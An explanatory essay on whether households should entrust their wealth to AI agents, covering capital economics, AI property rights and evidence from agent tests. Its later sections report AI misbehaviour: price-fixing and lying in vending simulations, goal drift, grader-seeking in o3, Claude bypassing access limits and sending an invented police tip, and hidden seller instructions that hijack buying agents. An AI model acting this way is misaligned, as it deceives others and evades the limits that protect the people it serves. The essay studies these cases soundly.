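|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| 10% | 79% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 32% | 3% | 0.1% |

With a 1% leak, the owners would lose half their share only after the economy had grown by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. With a 50% leak, fourfold growth would be enough. So the argument works only if agents capture a substantial part of the gains. Existing owners may well capture less than half of the new value in fast-growing industries today, but nobody in this debate has measured how much they capture. Much of the rest goes to workers, who spend most of it, and to founders. Wealth that goes to founders reduces the household's share without reducing humanity's.

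If agents instead charge a yearly fee of a fraction f of the fund's assets and reinvest it, the owners' share after t years is e^(−ft), however fast the economy grows. A 1% fee halves their share in about 69 years. If wealth grows at 5% a year, it takes 138 years to increase a thousandfold, and the same fee leaves owners with 25%. If wealth grows at 30% a year, it takes 23 years, and they keep 79%. Rapid growth therefore favours owners who pay a fixed percentage of their assets over those who give up a percentage of their gains.

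Both formulas assume that the agents can own and save what they receive. If the law doesn't allow that, the payments go to whoever owns the agents, and wealth moves from one group of people to another. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving AI agents legal personhood so that others could sue them. The agents would then need assets of their own for a court to seize, so legal personhood could also let them accumulate wealth.

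Owners might also lose out because machines can copy themselves. The September 2025 version of Hadfield and Koh's chapter describes a model by economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from the others. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, the economy consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This is an extreme result from a simple model, but it is caused by a failure of monitoring.

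The leakage formula also treats k as constant, but k may rise if a household stops paying attention. Suppose its agents keep 1% of the gains during the first tenfold increase in total wealth, 10% during the second and 50% during the third. After this thousandfold growth, the household has about 25% of the total, compared with 93% if the leak had stayed at 1%.

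## Economic models of owners in a fully automated economy

How much owners lose to their AI agents depends partly on whether the agents can keep anything for themselves. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describe an economy in which the agents can't, because people own them. They predict that once machines can replace workers, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time, or to their heirs.

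"Capital in the 22nd Century", an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that inequality keeps growing unless something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world that no longer needs workers.

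### Why capital raises wages now

Capital means everything productive apart from labour, such as hammers, factories and computers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when rich people accumulate more capital, each piece of it earns less. Workers have more equipment, so their wages rise. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own all the oases in a desert. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they will have far more water to sell but earn less from it.

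Economists often write this as

Y = (0.4 · K^p + 0.6 · L^p)^(1/p),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and p measures how easily capital replaces labour. With one unit of each, output is 1, of which owners get 0.4 and workers 0.6. The table shows what happens if capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same.

| How well machines replace workers | Output | Owners' income | Workers' income | Owners' share |
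|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (p = −1) | 1.56 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 6% |
| Well (p = 0.5) | 3.48 | 2.36 | 1.12 | 68% |
| Perfectly (p = 1) | 4.60 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 87% |

If machines are poor substitutes for workers, a tenfold increase in capital cuts the owners' income to a quarter of its old level, so accumulation by the rich limits itself. If machines are perfect substitutes, each machine brings in as much income as before, and the owners' share approaches 100% as capital grows. Wages don't fall in any of these cases. Trammell and Patel's prediction requires labour to stop limiting production, but workers could still be well paid.

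The world still seems closest to the first row. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Full automation, in which human labour no longer limits production, would move the economy to the last row.

Even then, people might want to buy some things from other people. In Patel's 2026 interview *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Google DeepMind economist Imas describes an experiment in which buyers paid much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. If people soon have enough machine-made goods and spend the rest of their money on human performers, carers and teachers, wages could remain a large share of total income.

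Trammell thinks people could get enough of machine-made goods and spend the rest of their money on human work, but expects new machine-made goods to keep absorbing that money. A Mongolian centuries ago, who could imagine only more horses, yogurt and yurts, might have expected rich descendants to spend nearly everything on singers. Trammell also predicts, in line with the models of saving, that people who never get enough of what capital can provide will end up with most of the wealth. Limited wants could therefore support human jobs only while people with such wants still own a good part of the economy.

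### Who ends up owning the machines

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, income would be at least roughly as unequal as wealth is now. They expect the income coefficient to be higher than that, perhaps 0.95, because company shares should gain more from automation than ordinary houses. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

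Inequality would stay at its new level if everyone then saved the same share of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no accidents. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to concentrate further, in the hands of people who

- start out richest;
- save the most;
- invest closest to the Kelly rule, which aims at the fastest long-run growth;
- can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

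An AI agent can save and invest for a contented household, and a trust deed can bind its heirs, but neither can provide the initial wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Trammell and Patel suggest that anyone outside the richest group who wants a noticeable share should take unusually large risks. These risks will probably ruin them, so a person with limited wants would be foolish to follow this advice.

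Once wages no longer matter, a spending spree does lasting damage to a family's share of wealth. A surgeon today who squanders $1 million can rebuild it in about 14 years by saving $50,000 a year at a 5% return. A family that lives only on its fund has no salary to rebuild from, so it cannot recover if it spends everything. Suppose the family and a neighbour each own $10 million and earn 5% a year, and the family spends half its fund in one year. If both then reinvest all their returns, after about 14 years the family is back to $10 million, but the neighbour has $20 million. The family's share of their combined wealth stays at a third unless the neighbour also overspends or invests badly.

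Many large fortunes have shrunk because somebody eventually overspent. Trammell and Patel therefore expect owners to put more effort into preventing this, for example through trusts that pay heirs an income but don't let them spend the capital quickly. AI agents may also be better than people at sticking to a policy. In the United States, foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but that would barely slow the growth of a foundation whose annual return was several times higher.

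### Who owns what AI entrepreneurs build

Family fortunes also lose ground when newcomers start companies. New firms often grow fast by taking customers from old ones, and much of the gain goes to the new firms' founders and early employees. Money alone has been a poor substitute for such people. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, was founded two years before SpaceX and was better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX overtook it.

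Trammell and Patel think this source of new fortunes will disappear when entrepreneurs are themselves capital, "owned and passed down". Suppose investors own 60% of a new firm and the founder owns 40%, and the firm becomes worth $100 million. If the founder is a person, $40 million goes to a newcomer. If the founder is an AI system owned by a rich family, the family gets the $40 million. If the AI system owns itself, it gets the $40 million and is the newcomer.

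Under the second arrangement, humans keep the wealth, but the founder's stake goes to the family that owns the AI. A household with an index fund gets none of that stake unless it owns part of the AI system or of the company behind it.

In *Dos Capital*, a critique of the essay, Zvi objects that the highest returns would go to AI systems that seek them, so if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it. In a comment below the essay, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because a rapid transition creates new kinds of capital that AI systems would understand before human investors did. This is the leakage argument with AI systems as the owners of what leaks.

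It is less clear where independent AIs would get their first savings. People start with all the wealth, and an AI that anyone could copy cheaply would earn little more than it cost to run. Only the first few systems of a new kind might have skills scarce enough to save much. Zvi's conclusion that AIs would get everything therefore holds only if they are allowed to own property and either keep earning more than they cost to run or invest better than the people they compete with.

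### Whether the law should let AI systems own property

AI systems are property under present law. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that capable AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations already do. Their argument rests on human safety and doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

In one model, humans and an AI have different goals, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack, there would be no court in which to sue.

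Courts can enforce smaller bargains, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. Suppose each trade gives both sides 3 points and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by a surprise attack. Such bargains are hard to make under today's law because the AI's owner can forbid them or seize whatever the AI earns.

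The game shows that peace can last, but neither side has much reason to trust the other. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 points instead of none. The sum also gives every trade equal weight, however late it occurs. If there were a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading would end for good, the expected total would be only 3,000 points, and a surprise attack would earn more. More valuable trades would improve the odds of peace, but they might also give an attacker more to seize.

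Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* sets out Salib and Goldstein's further argument that AI rights would speed up growth. It compares AI systems to serfs, who had little reason to work hard or invent anything because someone else took the results, and cites a finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. Even if AIs consumed half of everything, people would eventually have more than they would without AI rights, provided the economy grew to over twice the size it would otherwise have reached. If rights raised growth from 4% to 5% a year, that would take about 72 years. A household with limited wants might accept this, even though humanity's share would have fallen to half.

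The comparison with serfs holds only if AI systems have goals of their own. Salib and Goldstein expect that they will, because nobody can yet reliably make AI systems share people's goals. But an agent that works hard only if it can keep the proceeds is a poor choice to manage a household's fund, and a loyal agent would work without keeping them.

Parents don't own what their grown-up children earn, and if an AI system had preferences as rich as a person's, it would be hard to justify its maker owning everything it earns. People who accept this moral argument may also accept that humans will end up with a small share of wealth, as long as it happens peacefully.

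The main argument against letting AIs own property is that humans might lose their wealth outright, rather than just hold a smaller share of the total. Zvi worries that once AIs own most things, they could agree to seize what humans have while respecting one another's claims. He also recognizes that AIs would find it hard to do business if they couldn't own anything. Companies could solve part of this problem, because a firm run by AI and owned by people can already sign contracts and hold assets. It could trade as usual, and the profits would belong to its shareholders. However, Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have a stake of their own in the legal system, and this arrangement wouldn't give them one.

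They would handle inequality by taxing large fortunes, whether people or AIs own them. That is reasonable as long as the government can still make very rich AI systems pay.

### Investments that small owners can't buy

A household with a loyal and capable agent could still fall behind if the agent can't buy the best investments. When Trammell and Patel wrote, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, but an American with an ordinary pension account couldn't. They report that private firms' share of American corporate capital had risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

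One reason is that more of a firm's value now lies in assets such as secret technology. Outsiders can't tell what a secret is worth, and the firm can't show it to everyone without giving it away. A large investor can pay for a private investigation. Suppose the research needed to add one percentage point to a fund's return costs $1 million a year. It would pay for itself only in a fund of more than $100 million. A household with $10 million would spend a tenth of its wealth on it every year. A thousand such households could pool their money and pay $1,000 each, but they would need a manager they could all trust.

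The disadvantage depends on how much of the economy is private. If private firms are a fifth of the market and return three percentage points more a year than public ones, an investor who holds the whole market earns 0.6 points more a year than one who holds only the public part. After 50 years of continuous compounding, a household limited to public firms has 74% as much as a whole-market investor who started with the same wealth. If the rich could put everything into private firms, the household would have 22% as much as a rich investor who started with the same wealth.

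Inequality could make this worse. Firms go public partly to reach more investors, and if a few people owned nearly everything, it would hardly be worth going public to reach everyone else's savings. But AI could make it cheaper to value firms, publish accounts and pool small sums. In the later interview with Patel, Trammell expects it to keep getting easier to own a share of the whole economy, despite the recent shift towards private firms.

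Rich people may also have better agents. Trammell and Patel assume that everyone with the same budget gets equally good investment advice, but this allows for bigger budgets to buy better advice. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If agents end up negotiating thousands of small transactions a day, even a slight difference in skill could add up.

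### Keeping property when nobody needs the owners

Pensioners do no paid work and still keep their property, so people don't automatically lose what they own when the economy no longer needs them. But working people have reasons to respect pensioners' claims, because they have parents and expect to retire themselves. If AI systems ran the courts, the police and the army, working people would no longer be the ones enforcing those claims.

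According to Kulveit's summary, *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that human control of a state depends on people doing the state's thinking, staffing its security forces, being able to revolt, and voting. Full automation would weaken the first three at about the same time as it made human labour unnecessary, and without them elections might give people little control. Kulveit adds that culture shapes what people want, so people might keep their money and votes but use them for ends that AI systems had taught them to want.

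Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive. Power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them, and AI may give many more people the means to do serious damage, for instance with engineered viruses. They don't recommend blackmail, but they think a society could deliberately find ways to keep power widely shared. They compare this to how some people started going to the gym when the physical work that had kept them fit disappeared.

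Kulveit replies that a virus would threaten people much more than a state run by machines. And if ordinary people could threaten the state with destruction, the state would have a strong reason to watch them closely or keep their numbers down. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on such a threat. Trammell and Patel's broader point, that people could design institutions to share power, may still be right, but they don't describe such an institution.

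Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is more hopeful about ordinary politics. He was responding to an essay that argued AI would let money buy any talent and so make today's social ranks permanent. Alexander thinks voters tolerate large fortunes partly because growth depends on rewarding people who build things, and that they would be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". He considers heavy taxes quite likely if elected governments keep control of AI. He suggests that AI systems should obey the government when it conflicts with the company that made them, though this would help only if the government stayed democratic.

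Alexander also expects some fortunes to shrink as families divide them among children, but others to stay whole. He gives an example of how quickly small savings might grow: if investments multiplied a thousandfold in the first year after a very rapid AI takeoff, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later. Such a return is extremely speculative, but if it happened, most people who saved a little early on would soon have all they wanted, and people born later might be the poor ones.

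A later post on the same site, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, calls rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and endless plenty. *Open Thread 415* concludes that people should avoid being very poor when the transition comes, but that growing a six-figure fortune to eight figures would bring them little more than pride. If that is right, most people with limited wants need some savings but not an agent that accumulates without limit.

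Others doubt that any savings would be safe. *On Owning Galaxies* criticises the assumption that property rights will survive superhuman AI, which people make when they expect to exchange their AI shares for moons and galaxies. Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on such rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

This objection is strongest if nobody controls the most powerful AI systems, in which case the household probably doesn't control its own agent either. If some people control them, the household's property depends on what those people want. An agent could spread the fund across several countries and hire good lawyers, but faster growth couldn't make up for losing the whole fund.

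### Taxes, spending rules and public funds

Some policies would protect people with limited wants by slowing down everyone else, or by doing the accumulating for them.

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. If a neighbour's fund returns 5% and a household's returns 4%, a yearly tax of 1% on the neighbour's wealth roughly cancels the difference, even if the neighbour's higher return comes from a better agent. The tax would reduce saving, which would slow growth in a fully automated economy. They think it would still be worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

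A tax on capital would be hard to collect, because factories that don't need workers could be built almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. At 100%, this takes less than a year. A tax haven could grow so quickly that other countries would no longer dare to punish it.

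Zvi thinks the major powers could enforce such a tax on Earth if they wanted to, but doubts that voters would still control them. A tax on land and other natural resources would be easier to enforce, because owners can't move land abroad. However, Trammell and Patel put natural resources at only about 5% of world income, which limits what the tax could raise.

People who care only about what they can buy may not need a tax on capital. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the prediction that labour's share will fall to zero from the claim that a global capital tax is needed. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, could give a contented household its $100,000 without discouraging saving. But ownership would keep concentrating, so the tax would do little for a household that fears what the largest owners might do with their power.

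Another option is a minimum spending rule, like the one American foundations face. If everyone had to spend at least 5% of their wealth each year and investments returned 5%, no fund would grow. The contented household with $10 million would have to spend $500,000 a year, five times what it wants, but it would no longer need an accumulating agent to keep its share. The required percentage would have to rise with returns. Zvi objects that the rule would cause enormous waste and that nobody could say what counts as spending. An owner who built a research laboratory, for example, might be consuming or investing.

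Trammell and Patel mention that governments might also need a *maximum* spending rate, to stop people from using up the only assets they will ever have. That would suit households that are content now but might be reckless later. It would also take away much of the freedom that wealth normally gives people.

Governments could instead own shares on people's behalf or hand them out, an idea sometimes called universal basic capital. In the interview, Trammell suggests using a broad tax to buy shares in AI companies. Imas prefers shares to a monthly cheque because shareholders have property rights, whereas people who live on a cheque depend on whoever is in power. But the government would have to choose the right companies, and shares wouldn't pay out soon enough to help someone who lost their job this year.

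A large public fund could afford to investigate private firms, and would give a stake to people who start with nothing. If it held the shares permanently, nobody could squander their stake. Citizens would still be delegating, though, with the government as their agent. The fund's managers could take too much or stop listening to citizens, and a household could do less about that than if it had hired the manager itself.

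Most proposals in public debate are less ambitious. Fortune (2026) lists several, including lower taxes on labour than on capital, taxes on computing power and on the tokens that AI models process, and a new fund for people harmed by the transition. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Vinod Khosla have called for drastic tax cuts for workers, while Senator Elizabeth Warren wants wealth taxes. Tax cuts for workers would help during the transition but would lose value as wages become a smaller share of income. Of these ideas, a wealth tax would do the most to slow the growth of the largest fortunes.

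### Selling a long-run share for a guaranteed income

People with limited wants could also stop competing and sell their claim on the distant future. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider trade between people with different values a more plausible route to a very good future than universal agreement. In their example, people who want to do good are a minority and bargain with those who want other things. The same reasoning applies to a household that wants a quiet life and a neighbour who wants galaxies, because each can give up something that matters much more to the other.

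Suppose the household again keeps only the $2 million it needs, but this time gives the other $8 million to the neighbour. In return, the neighbour promises to maintain the household's way of life whatever happens to investment returns or the price of land. The neighbour now has $18 million and spends nothing. After a century, the neighbour's wealth has grown to nearly $2.4 billion, and a payment of $100,000 would take less than a thousandth of the neighbour's yearly income. Even if the household's way of life became ten times as expensive, paying for it would take less than a hundredth of that income.

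By then the household would have almost no way to punish the neighbour for breaking the promise. A court could enforce it if the neighbour hadn't become powerful enough to ignore or replace the court. Salib and Goldstein's point about contracts not to attack applies here too, because the strength of a promise depends on what can still enforce it afterwards.

The household could keep its $10 million and give the neighbour its spare $400,000 a year for as long as the neighbour kept the promise. At first this would be a strong incentive, equal to 80% of the neighbour's own investment income of $500,000. After a century it would be about a third of 1% of that income, so a threat to stop paying would give the neighbour little reason to keep the promise.

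Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that threats and extortion could cancel the gains from such bargains. Anyone who knows how much the household values its guarantee could threaten to take it away unless the household gives them something.

Trammell and Patel expect AI agents to be better than people at committing to a policy, so the parties could set up an AI system to enforce the guarantee while they were still roughly equal. The system would have to be strong enough to coerce the neighbour even after the neighbour's fortune had grown a hundredfold. The household would then depend on an agent far more powerful than the AI fund manager it had avoided hiring.

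## Tests and incidents with AI agents that act for others

An agent that ran a household's fund for a century would have to keep making sound decisions and obeying people who rarely gave it orders. The evidence on whether AI agents can do this comes from real-money trials lasting weeks or months and simulations covering about a year at most. A fault that appears within a month is a serious concern because a longer job gives it more chances to do damage, but a month without faults is much weaker evidence of how an agent would perform over a century.

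### Running a shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulated a vending machine business and left a language model to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The model started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. Each step was easy, but performance often got worse as the runs went on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that failed after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one run the model tried to report the $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures didn't coincide with the point where the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

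The successor test lasts a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the test averages each model's results over five runs and adds complications such as suppliers who work against the agent. By the summer of 2026, models were making much more money. Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing machines on a busy simulated street in San Francisco and let them email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

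Claude Opus 5 got the top score in a vending machine simulation partly by cheating, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 then agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own, broke 11 agreements in total and lied to suppliers.

The owner of a real business could end up in court for an agent's price fixing, even if the agent lied only to other people and the money went to the owner's account. The owner would also have no warning, because a bank balance looks the same whether the agent earned it honestly or not. Cheating isn't always profitable, either. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still did worse than expected.

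The $11,182 also doesn't measure how well an agent would manage a fortune. If the agent started with the benchmark's usual $500, it multiplied its money about 22 times in a year, but nearly all of the gain came from the work of running a shop. One vending machine can sell only so many drinks, so a second $500 would have added little. A household with $10 million needs an agent that can find good uses for a large amount of capital, which the benchmark doesn't test.

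Other researchers have tested agents on bigger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) has an agent run vending machines at several sites, and lists five other tests from the same year, including a supermarket and a group of up to four online shops that share a warehouse. It says little can be learned from final results alone about why an agent succeeded or failed, so it also tracks agents' performance at each site and over time. An owner who wanted to catch a problem early would need records like these as well as the account balance.

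Real customers were harder to deal with than simulated ones. In 2025 Anthropic had one of its Claude models, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius passed up easy profits, such as an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that Claudius lost money overall, had an identity crisis and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

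Anthropic later gave the shop newer models and better tools, such as software for keeping track of customers, and installed machines in New York and London. The business became profitable, but customers could still manipulate the agent, and it made legal mistakes. At one point it was willing to fix a price for onions months in advance, which has been illegal in the United States since 1958. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide.

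The shop went from losses to profits within a year, which suggests that a lack of ordinary business skill won't be the lasting obstacle. Manipulation may be harder to fix. Colleagues persuaded Claudius to give up its stock for fun, and a billion-dollar fund would attract people who try much harder.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of other real businesses. By August 2025 it had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents made all the business decisions, while people restocked the machines for a fee. Distill Intelligence reports that a later agent, Mona, which works in physical retail, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity. That may have been a sensible investment, but a manager who had wasted the money could give the same explanation, and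 only someone who knew the business well could tell the difference.

### Bargaining for someone else

A household's agent would also buy things, often from other agents. To study this, researchers at Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The agents search for each other, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and then pay. Because the researchers made up the customers and businesses, they knew what each customer wanted and could calculate how good each purchase was.

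The best models made close to the best possible purchases when the search gave them the right options, but they did much worse as the market got bigger. Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer. Some sellers hid instructions in their messages telling the customer's agent to pay them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these instructions, but with some weaker models the dishonest sellers got all the payments.

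So a weaker agent can cost its principal money, which fits the earlier evidence from Tomašev and colleagues that more capable assistants negotiate better deals. How much this matters over decades depends on what the agent is buying. Suppose a household with $10 million consumes $100,000 a year, and a weak agent pays 5% too much for all of it. The household could cover the extra $5,000 a year by setting aside another $100,000 once, or 1% of its fund, at a 5% return.

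Now suppose the agent loses 0.2% whenever it trades the assets in the fund itself, and it trades the whole fund five times a year. That costs one percentage point of return every year, so the loss keeps growing instead of happening once. An agent that bought an index fund and held it would avoid nearly all of this loss, even if it bargained badly.

The market experiment tested only single purchases, and its models are now more than a year old. An owner could also correct the agent's tendency to take the first offer by telling it to wait for several. The hidden instructions are more worrying because sellers can keep inventing new ones as long as the household has money.

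### Keeping to a goal

Under the household's plan, an agent would spend decades making money and then, when asked, use it for something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested a small version of this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Each of their agents managed a simulated share portfolio with one of two conflicting goals, maximizing profit or minimizing emissions.

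In some runs the agents received messages that pushed them towards the wrong goal. In others, an agent whose real goal was low emissions first had a phase of making profit as a means to that end, and then had to return to it. *Technical Report* (2025), another version of the work, found that every agent drifted from its goal under pressure, and that longer profit-making phases caused more drift. The size of the effect varied a lot between models.

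The household should fear a failure close to this one, in which an agent gets worse at switching back the longer it has made money. But drift fell considerably when the researchers gave agents firmer instructions to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore any others. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly the length of a novel).

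An AI fund manager would read and write far more than a novel's worth of text over a century, but it wouldn't have to do so in a single session. The household could start a fresh copy each morning with the original instructions and let it read the previous day's notes.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that the notes could be a problem. Newer models in the same trading simulation mostly kept to their goals, even under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, many continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A fresh copy with perfect instructions could pick up drift from its predecessor's records. If a fund changed agents every few years, each replacement would be another chance for the new agent to inherit drift, or for a better model to notice it.

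The follow-up also measured drift differently, basing the score on the current state of the portfolio. If an agent that is meant to cut emissions buys oil shares in the third quarter and sells them in the fifth, its drift score returns to zero, whereas a cumulative measure would keep counting the lapse. In a second simulation, agents ranked emergency room patients, and the researchers counted inversions, meaning pairs of patients in the wrong order. If the correct order is A, B, C, D and the agent puts D first, there are three inversions, because D is ahead of three patients who need help sooner.

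Being able to return to zero is reassuring for shares, which an agent can sell again, but less so for gifts, wars or anything else it can't undo. There were also only ten runs per experiment in the trading simulation and five in the emergency room, so the tests could easily have missed a fault that struck one fund in a hundred over a year.

### Pleasing whoever checks the results

An agent can also keep to a goal for the wrong reason. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what the user wants or what it thinks the grader will reward. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that models of both kinds behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

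Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each version on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one way of writing a loop in a computer program and users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. Højmark and colleagues then measured

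grader gap = (how often the first copy writes loops the first way) − (how often the second copy does).

If the first copy uses that style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points, which means the model favors the grader. The gap would be negative if the model favored users and about zero if it ignored both.

The gap tended to grow from early versions to late ones, whether the other party was the user or OpenAI's leadership. It stayed small when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other. To check the method, the researchers tried it on a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

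The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty, a more serious matter than loops. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. In another, the model would suffer for refusing to falsify reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

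A household that judged its agent by an annual statement would be relying on a similar kind of grader, and would learn only that the agent was good at producing satisfactory statements. Hiring an auditor might help, but an agent of this sort would then try to satisfy the auditor. It might also behave differently in years when it thought nobody would read the audit, and such years are especially likely for someone with limited wants.

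Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 from before any safety training, so their result doesn't measure the behaviour of the product that people used. They warn, however, that safety training may not remove the tendency, because punishing bad behaviour might only change the model's beliefs about what gets rewarded. The result also may not apply to a model that a household runs at home. Such a model may no longer be graded, and nobody knows how the tendency would change then.

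### Working around limits

Some agents have broken rules without any researcher tempting them to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases from the company's tests and daily work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

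Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude sent the police an invented tip. A household that rarely checked its fund might not find out for years if its AI agent did something similar.

Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations. Nothing in the four categories suggests that Claude was trying to gain anything for itself. It mostly seems to have treated restrictions as obstacles to finishing a task. An agent trying to raise a household's return might treat the restrictions that protect the household, such as a ban on borrowing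 or a cap on how much can go into one company, in the same way.

Anthropic's list doesn't include how often Claude does such things, and the rate matters a great deal over decades. If an agent does something seriously wrong once in a million tasks, a tester who watched 10,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of seeing no such failure. At 1,000 tasks a day, the same agent would fail this way about 36 times in a century.

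### Agents that outsiders take over

An obedient agent can still be dangerous if someone other than its owner gives it orders. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) reports that the hackers used fake job interviews and one of the exchange's own AI tools. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), they had been at work for months. They also used a tampered download for software developers and eventually reached the devices of engineers who looked after the exchange's wallets.

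The thieves were able to use the victim's own AI tool because they had gained access to it. The theft didn't require the tool to turn against its owner. Binance's account doesn't show that the theft would have failed without AI, since fake job interviews and tampered downloads can work without it.

Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the thieves made thousands of seemingly automated transactions within days to hide where the stolen money came from. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by the end of October, but a household that lost its only fund would have no other money to replace it.

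One theft isn't enough evidence to estimate how often agents will be hijacked, but a fund meant to last a century has to survive every attempt. People with limited wants have an advantage because they can more easily accept strict limits on withdrawals. The household needs only $100,000 a year, so it could have its bank refuse any larger payment out of the fund unless two family members appear in person. The agent could still buy and sell investments inside the fund. A thief who controlled the agent would have to steal indirectly, for example by making it buy worthless shares from an accomplice at a high price. The rule would be much more annoying for an insatiable owner who wanted to put money into new ventures every week.

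### Changing what the owner wants

If an agent always obeys its owner, a rival can redirect it by changing what the owner wants. Christiano saw such persuasion as one way to defeat a loyal agent, and recent experiments give some idea of how easily AI can change people's minds.

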